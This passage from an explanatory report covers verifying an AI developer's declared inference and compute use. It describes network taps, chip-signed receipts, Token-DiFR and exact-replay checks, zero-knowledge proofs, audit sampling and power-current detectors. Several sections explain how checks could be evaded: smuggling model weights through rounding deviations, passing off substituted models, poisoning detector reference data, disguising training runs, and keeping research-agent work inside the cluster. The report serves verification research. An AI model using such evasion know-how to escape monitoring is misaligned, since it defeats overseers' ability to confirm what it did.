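This works only if someone keeps the traffic, which conflicts with zero data retention. Software can recreate an answer from its prompt, but someone must have stored the prompt. A developer that had honoured its customers' contracts would therefore fail the challenge in the same way as one that had destroyed evidence. Letting customers store the text themselves might solve this. The bank would supply its own text to the sealed computers, though that text would have to reproduce the original packets byte for byte.

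The tap may also be unable to identify the user, because it sits behind the gateway, where traffic may carry an internal request number but no customer name. The inspector still needs the gateway's account records to connect the session to the bank, and the developer should commit to those records separately.

### Where the tap goes and what it has to block

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, describes the tap in more detail. It places the tap just inside the data centre's front gateway, which removes the encryption that protects traffic on the internet, so the tap can hash readable text. If the data centre also encrypts its internal links, the tap hashes the encrypted version and the developer stores the keys for later.

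An example in the paper shows how the developer would find the text behind a hash. Suppose the tap hashes 150 packets at a time and each packet carries one token of output. Two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins at token 31. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the developer looks it up and supplies both prompts and the parts of the answers that the hash covers. Hashing more packets at a time leaves fewer hashes to store but means rerunning more inference for each challenge.

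Hashing tokens in very small groups would also reveal the text. A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If the tap hashed every token separately, in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and look up each token by its hash. The authors calculate that one specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens per message, or hashing about 100 packets together, which removes the problem.

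Storage is cheap compared with the chips. For a data centre with 100,000 chips running at full capacity for a year, the paper estimates 1,260 petabytes of traffic, which would fit on drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. The estimate assumes a wasteful format of 200 bytes per token. On the same assumption, the invented developer's 8 trillion tokens would fill at most 1.6 petabytes, or 58 hard drives costing about €29,000. If each hash covered 150 packets, the verifier would have to keep less than two terabytes of hashes.

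The harder task is to stop the developer from sending hidden information past the tap. The developer could hide a message in the spare fields and adjustable numbers of network packets, or in the gaps between packets. The proposed device therefore overwrites the free fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields need random values for security, and neither side would trust random numbers from the other, so each side's machine commits to a number before both reveal theirs, and the device combines them.

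The largest gap is in the model's answers. Rerunning inference on different equipment can give slightly different results, so an inspector has to tolerate small deviations, and a developer could hide a message in them. The paper estimates that these deviations could carry roughly 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a developer could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full output in under three days. Exactly reproducible inference would close the gap, so the tap's value depends partly on the recomputation methods in the next section.

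Even a perfect tap of this kind records only what crosses the boundary. A research agent could run the model inside the cluster all week and leave its results there, and the tap would have little or nothing to hash. The paper accepts this limit and aims to stop the results of secret work from getting out. That isn't enough to verify the invented developer's cap on internal use, so the verifier would also need taps between the chips or an account of how the chips' time was used.

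### Receipts signed by the chip

A device next to the chip could record work that never leaves the cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read the data and instructions going in and out. After each piece of work, this "guarantee processor" issues a receipt that records which data the chip processed and how, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only a holder of the key can produce it, and the enclosure wipes the key if someone tries to break in.

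The processors can combine their receipts so that the verifier learns very little. If three chips contributed to one result, their receipts might give the number of operations each performed. A second receipt would give only the total, and a third would show only that the total was below an agreed limit. For inference, the receipts could show that the chips ran an approved model with particular safeguards switched on. They could also show that a chip was idle, which a tap can't establish just because it detects no traffic.

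The verifier has to trust the processor, its maker and its enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says that states could probably defeat the best enclosures available. An attacker who extracted one key could sign any number of false receipts in that processor's name. Cankaya doubts that two rival states could ever agree to trust the same complex chip. He cites researchers who hid a malicious change by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon during manufacture. The circuit's layout stayed the same, and the change was almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. With taps, each side can rely on its own processors and check the other's output, and both must trust only simple parts, such as glass fibre splitters.

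Detailed receipts also produce a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing everything a chip executes would take about 10 kilobytes a second. For the invented developer's 10,000 chips, that comes to roughly 260 terabytes in 30 days. A data centre could easily store that much, but the small processor beside each chip lacks the storage and would have to summarise the records as it went.

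A less ambitious version replaces the running description with hashes of everything in the chip's memory, which the secure hardware takes at random moments and keeps. An auditor later asks for the full contents of memory at two of those moments, and for the code and data that turned the first into the second. This is simpler to build but reveals far more of the developer's work to the auditor.

Baker and colleagues expect that features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, while taps and other external devices may be the best way to make existing chips verifiable. The two could be used together, with a tap catching traffic for which no chip had issued a receipt and receipts covering the internal work that the tap misses. Neither would identify the person who sent a prompt.

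### What exists and what is still on paper

Providers already keep logs, bills and audit trails, and hashing them hourly would need only ordinary software. A developer could start next month if a verifier asked. OpenAI lets Enterprise and Edu customers export logs and metadata from their ChatGPT workspaces, and these exports would give an inspector a second copy of some records.

Network taps are also common outside AI. Cankaya points to the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and store trading traffic in Frankfurt, and to wiretapping equipment at about 100 American service providers. But the operators of these taps trust their own equipment, and nobody has yet shown a tap that two hostile states could both accept.

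The device in the fingerprinting paper exists only as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times too slow for a single 100-gigabit data-centre link. Other researchers have removed disguised messages from traffic at that higher speed with a reprogrammed network switch. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need the same function in fixed circuits, which are harder to subvert, but nobody has built such circuits. The fingerprinting paper estimates that a small demonstration would take a few engineers a few months.

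Cankaya's complete system is at an earlier stage. He leaves its secure installation to later work and lists basic open questions, including how to power the taps safely and what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre. That traffic affects the system's cost, which he thinks has to stay below 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and preferably below 1 per cent, for companies and governments to accept the system.

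No full version of chip-signed receipts exists, but related technology already works. Nvidia's H100 chip can encrypt its traffic and attest to its configuration, and in 2025 the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using secure hardware to produce credible records of how a model was trained. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call their receipt mechanisms rough sketches. Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that if manufacturers built the processor into new chips, those chips would displace older ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after the work began. Replacing the network card beside each existing chip could be faster, though an attacker could disconnect the card more easily.

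## Testing whether the recorded inference is what ran

A developer can commit to a log that contains false entries. For example, an entry could record that the declared weights produced the answer to a prompt when another model produced it. The developer might have run a compressed copy to use fewer chips, or a helpful-only version to answer requests that the declared model refuses.

An inspector can rerun the prompt on the declared weights, inside the sealed computers in the developer's data centre, and compare the new answer with the recorded one. However, the two answers often differ even when no one has cheated.

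### Why repeating a run can change the text

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it reaches 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but running a large model takes billions of additions per token.

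To save time, a chip splits each long sum into pieces and adds the pieces in parallel. How it splits the sum depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip is processing together. Batch size changes from moment to moment with customer traffic.

These differences rarely change which token the model picks. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can decide between them, and the rest of the text may then diverge because each token depends on the ones before it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. An inspector who required identical text would therefore accuse honest developers.

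### Scoring each token

Token-DiFR, the main method in that paper, measures how far each recorded token is from the one the inspector's own copy of the model would have chosen. It relies on the way models make random choices. At each step, the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The sampler, the software that picks the token, adds random noise to each logit and takes the token with the highest total:

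*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. The noise *g*ᵢ is drawn from the Gumbel distribution so that each token is chosen with the probability the model gives it. A computer generates this noise from a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the same seed and software gets the same noise. If the inspector knows the seed and the record is accurate, a rerun can differ from the record only through rounding errors in the logits.

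The test then has four steps:

1. The developer and the verifier agree on the weights, number format, temperature and sampling software, and the developer records the seed for each session.
2. The inspector feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the model together. This is faster than writing the answer again, often by three to five times, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.
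3. At each position, the inspector recreates the noise and finds the token *t̂* with the highest total. The recorded token *t\** gets the score *z*(*t̂*) − *z*(*t\**), which is zero if the two tokens are the same.
4. The inspector averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

Suppose the inspector's totals are 5.31 for "fix", 5.30 for "patch" and 2.10 for "delete". If the log has "patch", the score is 0.01, a gap that rounding could easily explain. If it has "delete", the score is 3.21, which rounding is much less likely to explain. Samplers also exclude very unlikely tokens. If the log has one of these, its score would be infinite, so the method caps each score to keep a single token from dominating the average.

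The inspector calibrates the threshold by running the declared model on trusted machines, with every type of chip and software that the parties accept, and seeing how high honest scores go. Accepting a wider range of equipment widens the range of honest scores, which makes small deviations harder to notice.

The developer also shouldn't be free to choose the seed after the answer has been generated. Otherwise, for a short answer, it could try different seeds until the declared model appeared to have written the text. To prevent this, the seed could come partly from a random number supplied by the customer, and the developer could commit to the seed along with the rest of the record.

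### How well the scores separate honest and false records

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million output tokens for each of nine configurations. Some configurations ran on different chips or software but had no deliberate faults. Others had a deliberate fault, such as the wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or weights stored in 4 bits each instead of 16. Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its behaviour.

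In honest runs, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of false batches a test catches against the share of honest batches it wrongly flags, across every possible threshold. The area under the whole curve is the chance that a randomly chosen false batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The reported AUC uses only the part of the curve with false-alarm rates up to 1 per cent, since a test that wrongly flags many honest users is of little practical use.

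Subtler changes took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for a compressed version of the model's working memory. For the largest model, the basic score couldn't reliably detect the small temperature change when the honest runs came from different kinds of chip, though it could when the inspector's equipment matched the developer's. The invented developer's sessions average 400,000 tokens, so even if only 1 per cent were output, a session would usually contain enough text to reveal quantization.

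The shared seed also makes the test hard to fool. A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures how improbable the recorded text is under the declared model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until its text was, on average, as improbable as the declared model's own. Token-DiFR still caught the substitution, because the individual tokens didn't match what the declared model would have generated with that seed.

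The deliberate faults did not include substituting a helpful-only version of the model, which matters more when the declared model is restricted. Such a version might answer ordinary questions almost exactly as the declared model does and differ mainly when a request is dangerous. If so, the inspector could miss the substitution in a sample of ordinary sessions and would have to test the dangerous ones to find it. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

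Token-DiFR needs the weights, the text and the sampling software, so for a closed model it has to run where the developer can protect them. Outsiders who can only send prompts need other ways to identify a model, which the section on access covers.

A high score doesn't prove cheating either. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI checked other companies that served its Kimi K2 model, some of their versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to its own in how they called tools. Anthropic once took weeks to find a bug that stopped its service from picking the most likely tokens. Cankaya warns that the test no longer deters cheating if a developer can pass off every mismatch as a malfunction, but that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as a violation. He recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical.

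### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Other tests use activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce its output. Activations reveal more than tokens do. For example, a quantized model often picks the same token as the original, but its activations still differ.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the developer saves the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, with their positions, after every 32 new tokens, because rounding affects large values least. The method encodes each set as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The invented developer's 8 trillion tokens would need about 65 terabytes if all of them were output, but most are input, so the real figure would be much lower. The inspector later runs the text through the model and checks that the activations roughly match the saved ones.

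TOPLOC made no mistakes in its original experiments, which changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single fixed threshold missed smaller changes such as quantization. Their version, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix to reduce thousands of numbers to a few, then measures the distance between the developer's reduced numbers and the inspector's. It detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and required the developer to send 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier methods did.

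Activation fingerprints can show that a text is consistent with a model, but not that the model wrote it. Suppose the invented developer's staff used a helpful-only model to write attack code. They could then feed the code through the declared model, save the activations, and pass the test. Token-DiFR would probably catch this, because the declared model with the recorded seed would have chosen different words.

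How much this weakness matters depends on why the developer is cheating. A company that serves a cheap model to save money gains little, because it still has to run the expensive one to get the fingerprints. But a developer hiding what a forbidden model did would be willing to pay for the extra run. For deployment claims, it is therefore best to combine fingerprints with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of tokens.

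### Reproducing the run exactly

An inspector wouldn't need to tolerate rounding errors if they could be predicted. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that they usually can. He repeated runs of several open models with standard software and got identical results, down to the last bit, whenever five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
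- the exact weights
- the way the chips divided the work
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change, and the fifth adds one whole number to the record for each step. The exception was software that uses "atomic" additions, in which parallel parts of the chip add to a running total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found atomic additions in a few routines for quantized models.

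The inspector doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. In a test on one part of a small Qwen model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this kind, but Cankaya expects that supporting them won't require new types of arithmetic.

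Exact replay could also expose use that the log leaves out. Suppose the log records a batch of eight requests, but the developer added a ninth for its own research. The larger batch can change the rounding in the other eight answers, in which case a replay with a batch of eight wouldn't match. This doesn't always work, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

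Some developers eliminate the effect of batch size, which makes replay simpler but removes this clue. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first software to do so reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent, and a later version by about 34 per cent. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20 per cent for the earlier work, and notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 model. To preserve the clue, a verifier might require software whose results still depend on batch size.

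Other researchers are more cautious about exact replay. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a much longer list of things to record, including the order of requests and the state of the cache that stores earlier work, and warns that even recording everything on the list doesn't guarantee an exact replay. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, repeated 20 runs on the same input and found that four gave different tokens. They attribute the differences to the order of operations on the chip but haven't identified the routine responsible. *BlockLock* (2026) achieved complete agreement in 1,336 test conditions by fixing the shape of each batch, but any change of hardware or drivers requires validating the setup again.

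A developer with one data centre and stable software could probably meet these conditions. One that updates its software every few days would have to preserve each version. An inspector might use Token-DiFR for most checks and exact replay only for disputed ones.

### Proving the answer without showing the model

All of these tests require someone to run the weights again. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could instead give the verifier a file showing that the committed weights produced the answer, without revealing the weights. The verifier would check the file on an ordinary computer and wouldn't need a sealed room.

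The main obstacle has been the amount of computation a proof requires. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network) of a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer systems are faster or handle larger models, but they have different tradeoffs.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves inference by a 32-billion-parameter model much faster, but the proofs gradually reveal the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. The proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's most likely next token matches the original's 86.3 per cent of the time, so a developer would have to serve the altered version to its customers. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters, but it also uses a whole-number version and doesn't check the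 random choice of tokens.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes a system designed to prove what a production server computed, including rounding, while hiding the weights and any hidden prompts. The server records intermediate results as it runs and commits to them. A random challenge then selects some pieces of the computation, and the proof shows that each selected piece is within the rounding error allowed for that operation.

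| System | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one forward pass | About 2.4 seconds for a 7-billion version | Yes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | About 13.9 hours for one inference, mostly spent running a whole-number version | 46 seconds | No |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |
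| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one reply | 10.8 seconds | Yes |

FlashProve-Next's result is for a very small model. Including preparation, the proof took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the answer, and took up 8 megabytes. Song also ran a 4-billion-parameter model, but with only six random samples, compared with 153 in the smaller model's proof. The invented developer's model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, and nobody has shown that the method works at that size.

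The default settings are also loose enough that a provider could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass every time. Song chose these limits to catch wholesale substitution, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, which makes nearly all the sampled pieces wrong. Reducing the limit to 10 per cent would take about 6.6 times as many samples and raise the cost roughly in proportion. Even then, a developer could change a few words in a long answer undetected.

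Proving a response takes about 100 times as much computation as generating it, so proving 1 per cent of responses would double a provider's computation. Song's plan relies on auditing no more than that share. A verifier may need proofs of far fewer responses. Proving 3,000 of the invented developer's 20 million sessions would add only about 1.5 per cent to its computation if the same ratio held for a large model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a compromise that needs less computation, in which the developer commits to the activations and reveals a random path through them. This takes milliseconds, but its security depends on assumptions about how models behave as well as on cryptography, and each proof reveals some of the weights.

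Even a perfect proof shows only that the developer has a valid computation that matches the record. It can't show which chips ran that computation or what else they ran. The hypothetical developer could have the declared model answer a harmless prompt and log that as an internal session, which would pass every test in this section, and use the rest of its chip time for something it never logged.

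### How many records to check

The inspector can't rerun everything, but it can choose records at random after the developer has committed to them. If a share *p* of the records is false, one random check misses the falsehoods with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

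With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, *P* is about 0.95. Therefore, 3,000 checks that find no false records give 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.1 per cent of the records are false. If the true share were higher, the chance of finding none would be less than 5 per cent. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

Whether the 0.1 per cent limit applies to sessions or tokens depends on how the inspector draws the sample. If every session is equally likely to be picked, a clean result still allows for up to 20,000 false sessions, which could be the longest ones. At 4 million tokens each, ten times the average, they would contain 80 billion tokens. The inspector can prevent this by picking random tokens from the log and checking the sessions they belong to, which makes longer sessions proportionally more likely to be checked. A clean result then limits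 false records to 0.1 per cent of all tokens, or 8 billion of the 8 trillion.

The table shows how the work grows as the limit tightens. It assumes sessions of equal length and accelerators that run at a third of their peak speed. It leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. In long sessions, attention can take more work than everything else combined.

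| Clean checks needed for 95 per cent confidence | Largest share of tokens that could be false | Tokens | Accelerator-days to rerun the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 80 billion | 1.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 8 billion | 17 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 800 million | 170 |
| 300,000 | 0.001 per cent | 80 million | 1,700 |

The developer's 10,000 chips provide 300,000 accelerator-days in the period, so even the work in the last row would use less than 1 per cent of them. Imitating the chips on ordinary processors would be much slower. Under Cankaya's assumptions, 3,000 checks would keep at least 115 server processors busy for a month.

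How reassuring a limit of 8 billion tokens is depends on the claim being checked. It is small compared with the 100 billion tokens between the developer's reported internal use and its cap. If a developer needed to falsify that much, a few hundred checks would very probably catch it. Repeated cheating is also more likely to be caught. If a developer falsified 0.01 per cent of its tokens every month, 3,000 checks a month would have a 26 per cent chance of catching it in any one month but a 97 per cent chance over a year. Cankaya expects states that join an agreement to want to keep any cheating secret, so the risk of even one detection could be enough to deter them.

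The same limit is not very reassuring when a single session could do serious harm, for instance by producing working attack code. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one false session among 20 million, the inspector would have to check 19 million. It would do better to check a larger share of the sessions where a false record would matter most, such as those that mention weapons or come from the developer's own research staff, and a smaller share of the rest.

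The formula also assumes that every check of a false record catches it. If the test catches only half of them, the inspector needs about 6,000 clean checks for the same confidence. False alarms can also flag an honest developer. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, that developer would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 checks without a flag. For a 95 per cent chance, the rate would have to be below about one in 58,000, far stricter than the 1 per cent limit in the Token-DiFR experiments. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on a second test for flagged sessions, such as exact replay, and on how many unexplained mismatches they will accept.

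## Accounting for computation the records leave out

Rerunning recorded sessions can't reveal the ones a developer left out of its log. But the omitted sessions also ran on chips, and a chip can do only a limited amount of arithmetic in a month. In compute accounting, an inspector estimates how much computation the developer's chips could have done, subtracts the work documented in verified records, and examines the remainder.

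If declared work explains nearly all the computation, the chips had no capacity left for large undeclared jobs. This method applies only to chips the verifier knows about, and a later section covers the others.

### From tokens to operations

The inspector first has to express tokens and chips in the same unit, arithmetic operations. To process one token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations per active parameter. The invented developer's model has 200 billion active parameters, so it needs about 400 billion operations per token.

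| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Peak capacity | 10,000 accelerators × 10^15 operations a second × 2.59 million seconds | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Declared use | 8 trillion tokens × 400 billion operations | 3.2 × 10^24 |

Declared use comes to about 12 per cent of peak capacity. No chip runs at its peak for a month, so the remaining 88 per cent isn't necessarily hidden use.

The rule of two operations is also only approximate, and in long sessions it can underestimate or overestimate the computation. It omits attention, and if attention doubled the computation per token, the declared sessions would account for 25 per cent of peak capacity. But much of the text is earlier work that the agents reread, and providers often store the intermediate results so that the chips needn't process it again. If half of the 8 trillion tokens were stored repeats that took almost no new computation,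 the declared sessions would account for only 6 per cent. The log therefore has to record how long each session was and which tokens came from storage.

### Why utilization decides the result

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

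Utilization, the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity in use, is often low when a model generates text, because the chips must fetch the weights from memory for every new token while their arithmetic units sit idle. Handling many requests together in a batch raises utilization, since one fetch serves them all. Processing a long prompt also raises it, because the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. A developer may have good commercial reasons to keep batches small and accept low utilization, since smaller batches can give users faster answers.

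The inspector has to decide what utilization the developer *could* have reached, and the size of the possible omission depends almost entirely on that figure:

| Achievable utilization | Operations possible | Tokens that could be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 per cent | 3.24 × 10^24 | 0.1 trillion |
| 15 per cent | 3.9 × 10^24 | 1.7 trillion |
| 20 per cent | 5.2 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| 30 per cent | 7.8 × 10^24 | 11 trillion |

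If the chips ran at 30 per cent utilization, the developer could have hidden more tokens than it declared. It would reach its 20 per cent cap with only 125 billion unrecorded internal tokens, which would need less than 0.2 per cent of peak capacity. To rule them out by subtraction alone, the inspector would have to show that utilization could not have exceeded about 12.5 per cent, and nobody can estimate it that precisely from outside.

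Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do the accounting. The simplest is to count the hours chips were active and estimate how many of those hours the declared work would have needed at a high but realistic utilization. The developer's chips were available for 7.2 million chip-hours. Processing the declared tokens would have taken 5.9 million of these at 15 per cent utilization, or 3 million at 30 per cent.

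Assuming high utilization protects the verifier but can make an honest developer look guilty. If the developer ran its chips at 12 per cent utilization and the inspector assumed 30, about 60 per cent of its chip time would be unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilization that developers have achieved on similar work, and helping a less efficient developer reach it. They acknowledge that between rival states this help would mean transferring technology.

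Another approach is to estimate the operations from electricity. If *P* is the power the chips draw and *e* the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, the total over the period is:

*N* = ∫ *P*(*t*) · *e*(*t*) d*t*

Power is easy to measure, but a chip's efficiency depends on the type of arithmetic, how often it fetches data, its clock speed and its temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. An error of that size in the invented developer's declared work would amount to 80 to 160 billion tokens, roughly enough to exceed its cap.

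The same power reading can also have more than one explanation. Baker and colleagues imagine one server that could have done either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another that could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer could report 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, while actually doing 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. The inspector can counter this by rejecting any report in which swapping the jobs between the servers would have produced more of each.

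Recomputation further complicates this method. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The hardware then performs more operations than the model needs, and a developer could claim that hidden work was recomputation. Baker and colleagues would limit the ratio of operations performed to operations needed. For inference this ratio is normally one, which makes the method easier to apply to the invented developer. Speculative decoding is an exception, because the large model does some work on draft tokens that it then rejects.

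Their third method compares each chip's power use or data traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. The inspector doesn't need a count of operations, but has to know what pattern the declared work should produce.

### What the current drawn by a chip reveals

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this third method on one Nvidia H200 chip. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip trained a model, ran inference or sat idle. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work, which in this test meant inference and idling. It compared each new five-second stretch with those recordings and raised an alarm when three out of five successive stretches differed too much.

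The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In one disguise, the chip alternated between training and declared inference. The detector caught all 188 such episodes with a median delay of three seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

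At that rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 820,000 false alarms in 30 days. One alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate well, but a verifier would still need to monitor a sample of chips or require a longer run of suspicious readings. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on a single chip, while frontier models run on many. The experiments also did not include an operator who adjusted the disguise after studying the detector.

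The reference recordings are the obvious place to attack. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Contaminating the recordings with training was more dangerous. The detector's alarm threshold came from 340 stretches of permitted work, and adding only 18 stretches of training raised it enough that the detector missed every stretch of one kind of hidden training. Alarms on honest work did not increase, and a test with known, undisguised training would not have exposed the problem either, because the detector still caught more than 99 per cent of that training. The verifier therefore has to know what the chip is running during the reference recordings, perhaps by recomputing that work.

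Other classifiers learn from labelled examples of both training and inference. Kimpson describes two from earlier in 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, which also used the current drawn by a chip, identified training with 97 per cent accuracy on families of models that were not among its examples. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used readings from the chips themselves and reached 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip.

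Both detection methods did worse against some disguises that were not in their training data. The hardest disguise to detect mixed other work with a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra weights. The detection rate fell to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48 and 88 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp brought the rate back to at least 98 per cent with a second test, which looked for the moment when training updates the weights.

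Anyone who controls a machine can falsify its unprotected telemetry, so a probe that the developer can't touch is better evidence than the chip's own readings. But probes are harder to install at scale. Baker and colleagues note that a few ordinary meters could cover a whole data centre, but their readings would include power used by other processors, network equipment and cooling. Measuring each AI chip precisely might require installing a new part between the chip and its power supply, for thousands of chips. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

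For the hypothetical developer, these sensors can support the promise that the chips did no training and show when they were idle. If the chips were idle 40 per cent of the time, the number of tokens the developer could have hidden at 30 per cent utilization would fall from 11 trillion to 3.7 trillion. But a secret session run by the research staff is inference on the declared model, and there is no reason to expect it to draw current differently from a customer's session.

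### Testing whether a chip is idle

A developer can explain low utilization by saying that many of its chips were spares, broken or not yet in service. An inspector could test this by giving a supposedly idle chip some work and timing the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, designed four such challenges, each aimed at a different part of the chip:

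- a search for a number whose hash falls below a target, which occupies many of the chip's processors at once and can also fill much of its memory
- a multiplication of large random matrices, which uses the same circuits as most AI work
- a long chain of calculations that the chip can't split up, because each step needs the result of the one before
- a memory test, in which the chip hashes data that it can reach quickly only if the data is in its own memory

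The challenger includes fresh random data in each challenge so the developer can't prepare the answers in advance. The challenger then checks whether each answer is correct and how long it took. If the chip is also running a model, the two jobs compete for processors or memory, so the answer should arrive late. An answer from a slower chip or a remote data centre should also be late.

Monfared and colleagues present the timings as indicators of use, not proof. A late answer might have an innocent cause, and an on-time answer shows only that the chip had spare capacity during the challenge. The inspector would have to send challenges at random times, often enough that the developer couldn't clear other work off the chip before each one. In principle the developer could prove that spare chips did nothing else by running puzzles on them all month, but it would be paying for electricity and cooling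 just to produce evidence. The hash search in particular adds considerable power use and heat.

### Slow links and erased memory

Instead of looking for hidden training, the parties could slow it down by limiting the bandwidth between racks of chips. Large training runs split the work over many racks, which must keep exchanging updates to the model's weights. At one byte per parameter, a full update to a trillion-parameter model is a terabyte, which would take almost 28 hours to send over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second.

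Text needs far less capacity. The invented developer's 8 trillion tokens average about 3 million a second, which at four bytes per token is 12 megabytes a second for the entire data centre. If the chips were in racks of 72, limiting each rack to 10 megabytes a second would still allow more than 100 times that in total. Images and video would need more, and a generous limit for them would also leave room for training updates.

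*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* combines restrictions on the links between racks with two other measures. The first wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a newly trained version disappears before the developer can copy it to the machines that serve it. The second recomputes outputs so strictly that less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic could carry hidden data. Its author thinks any one of these measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that getting round them would take at least a year unless AI greatly sped up the research. That exception is serious because many of the proposed agreements are meant to slow AI-driven research.

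The obvious way to get around slow links is to have each rack train its own copy of the model and exchange compressed updates only occasionally. Frequent wipes would make this harder by limiting how far each copy could drift from the approved weights. The wipes would also destroy the output of a research agent that worked inside the cluster and sent nothing past the network tap.

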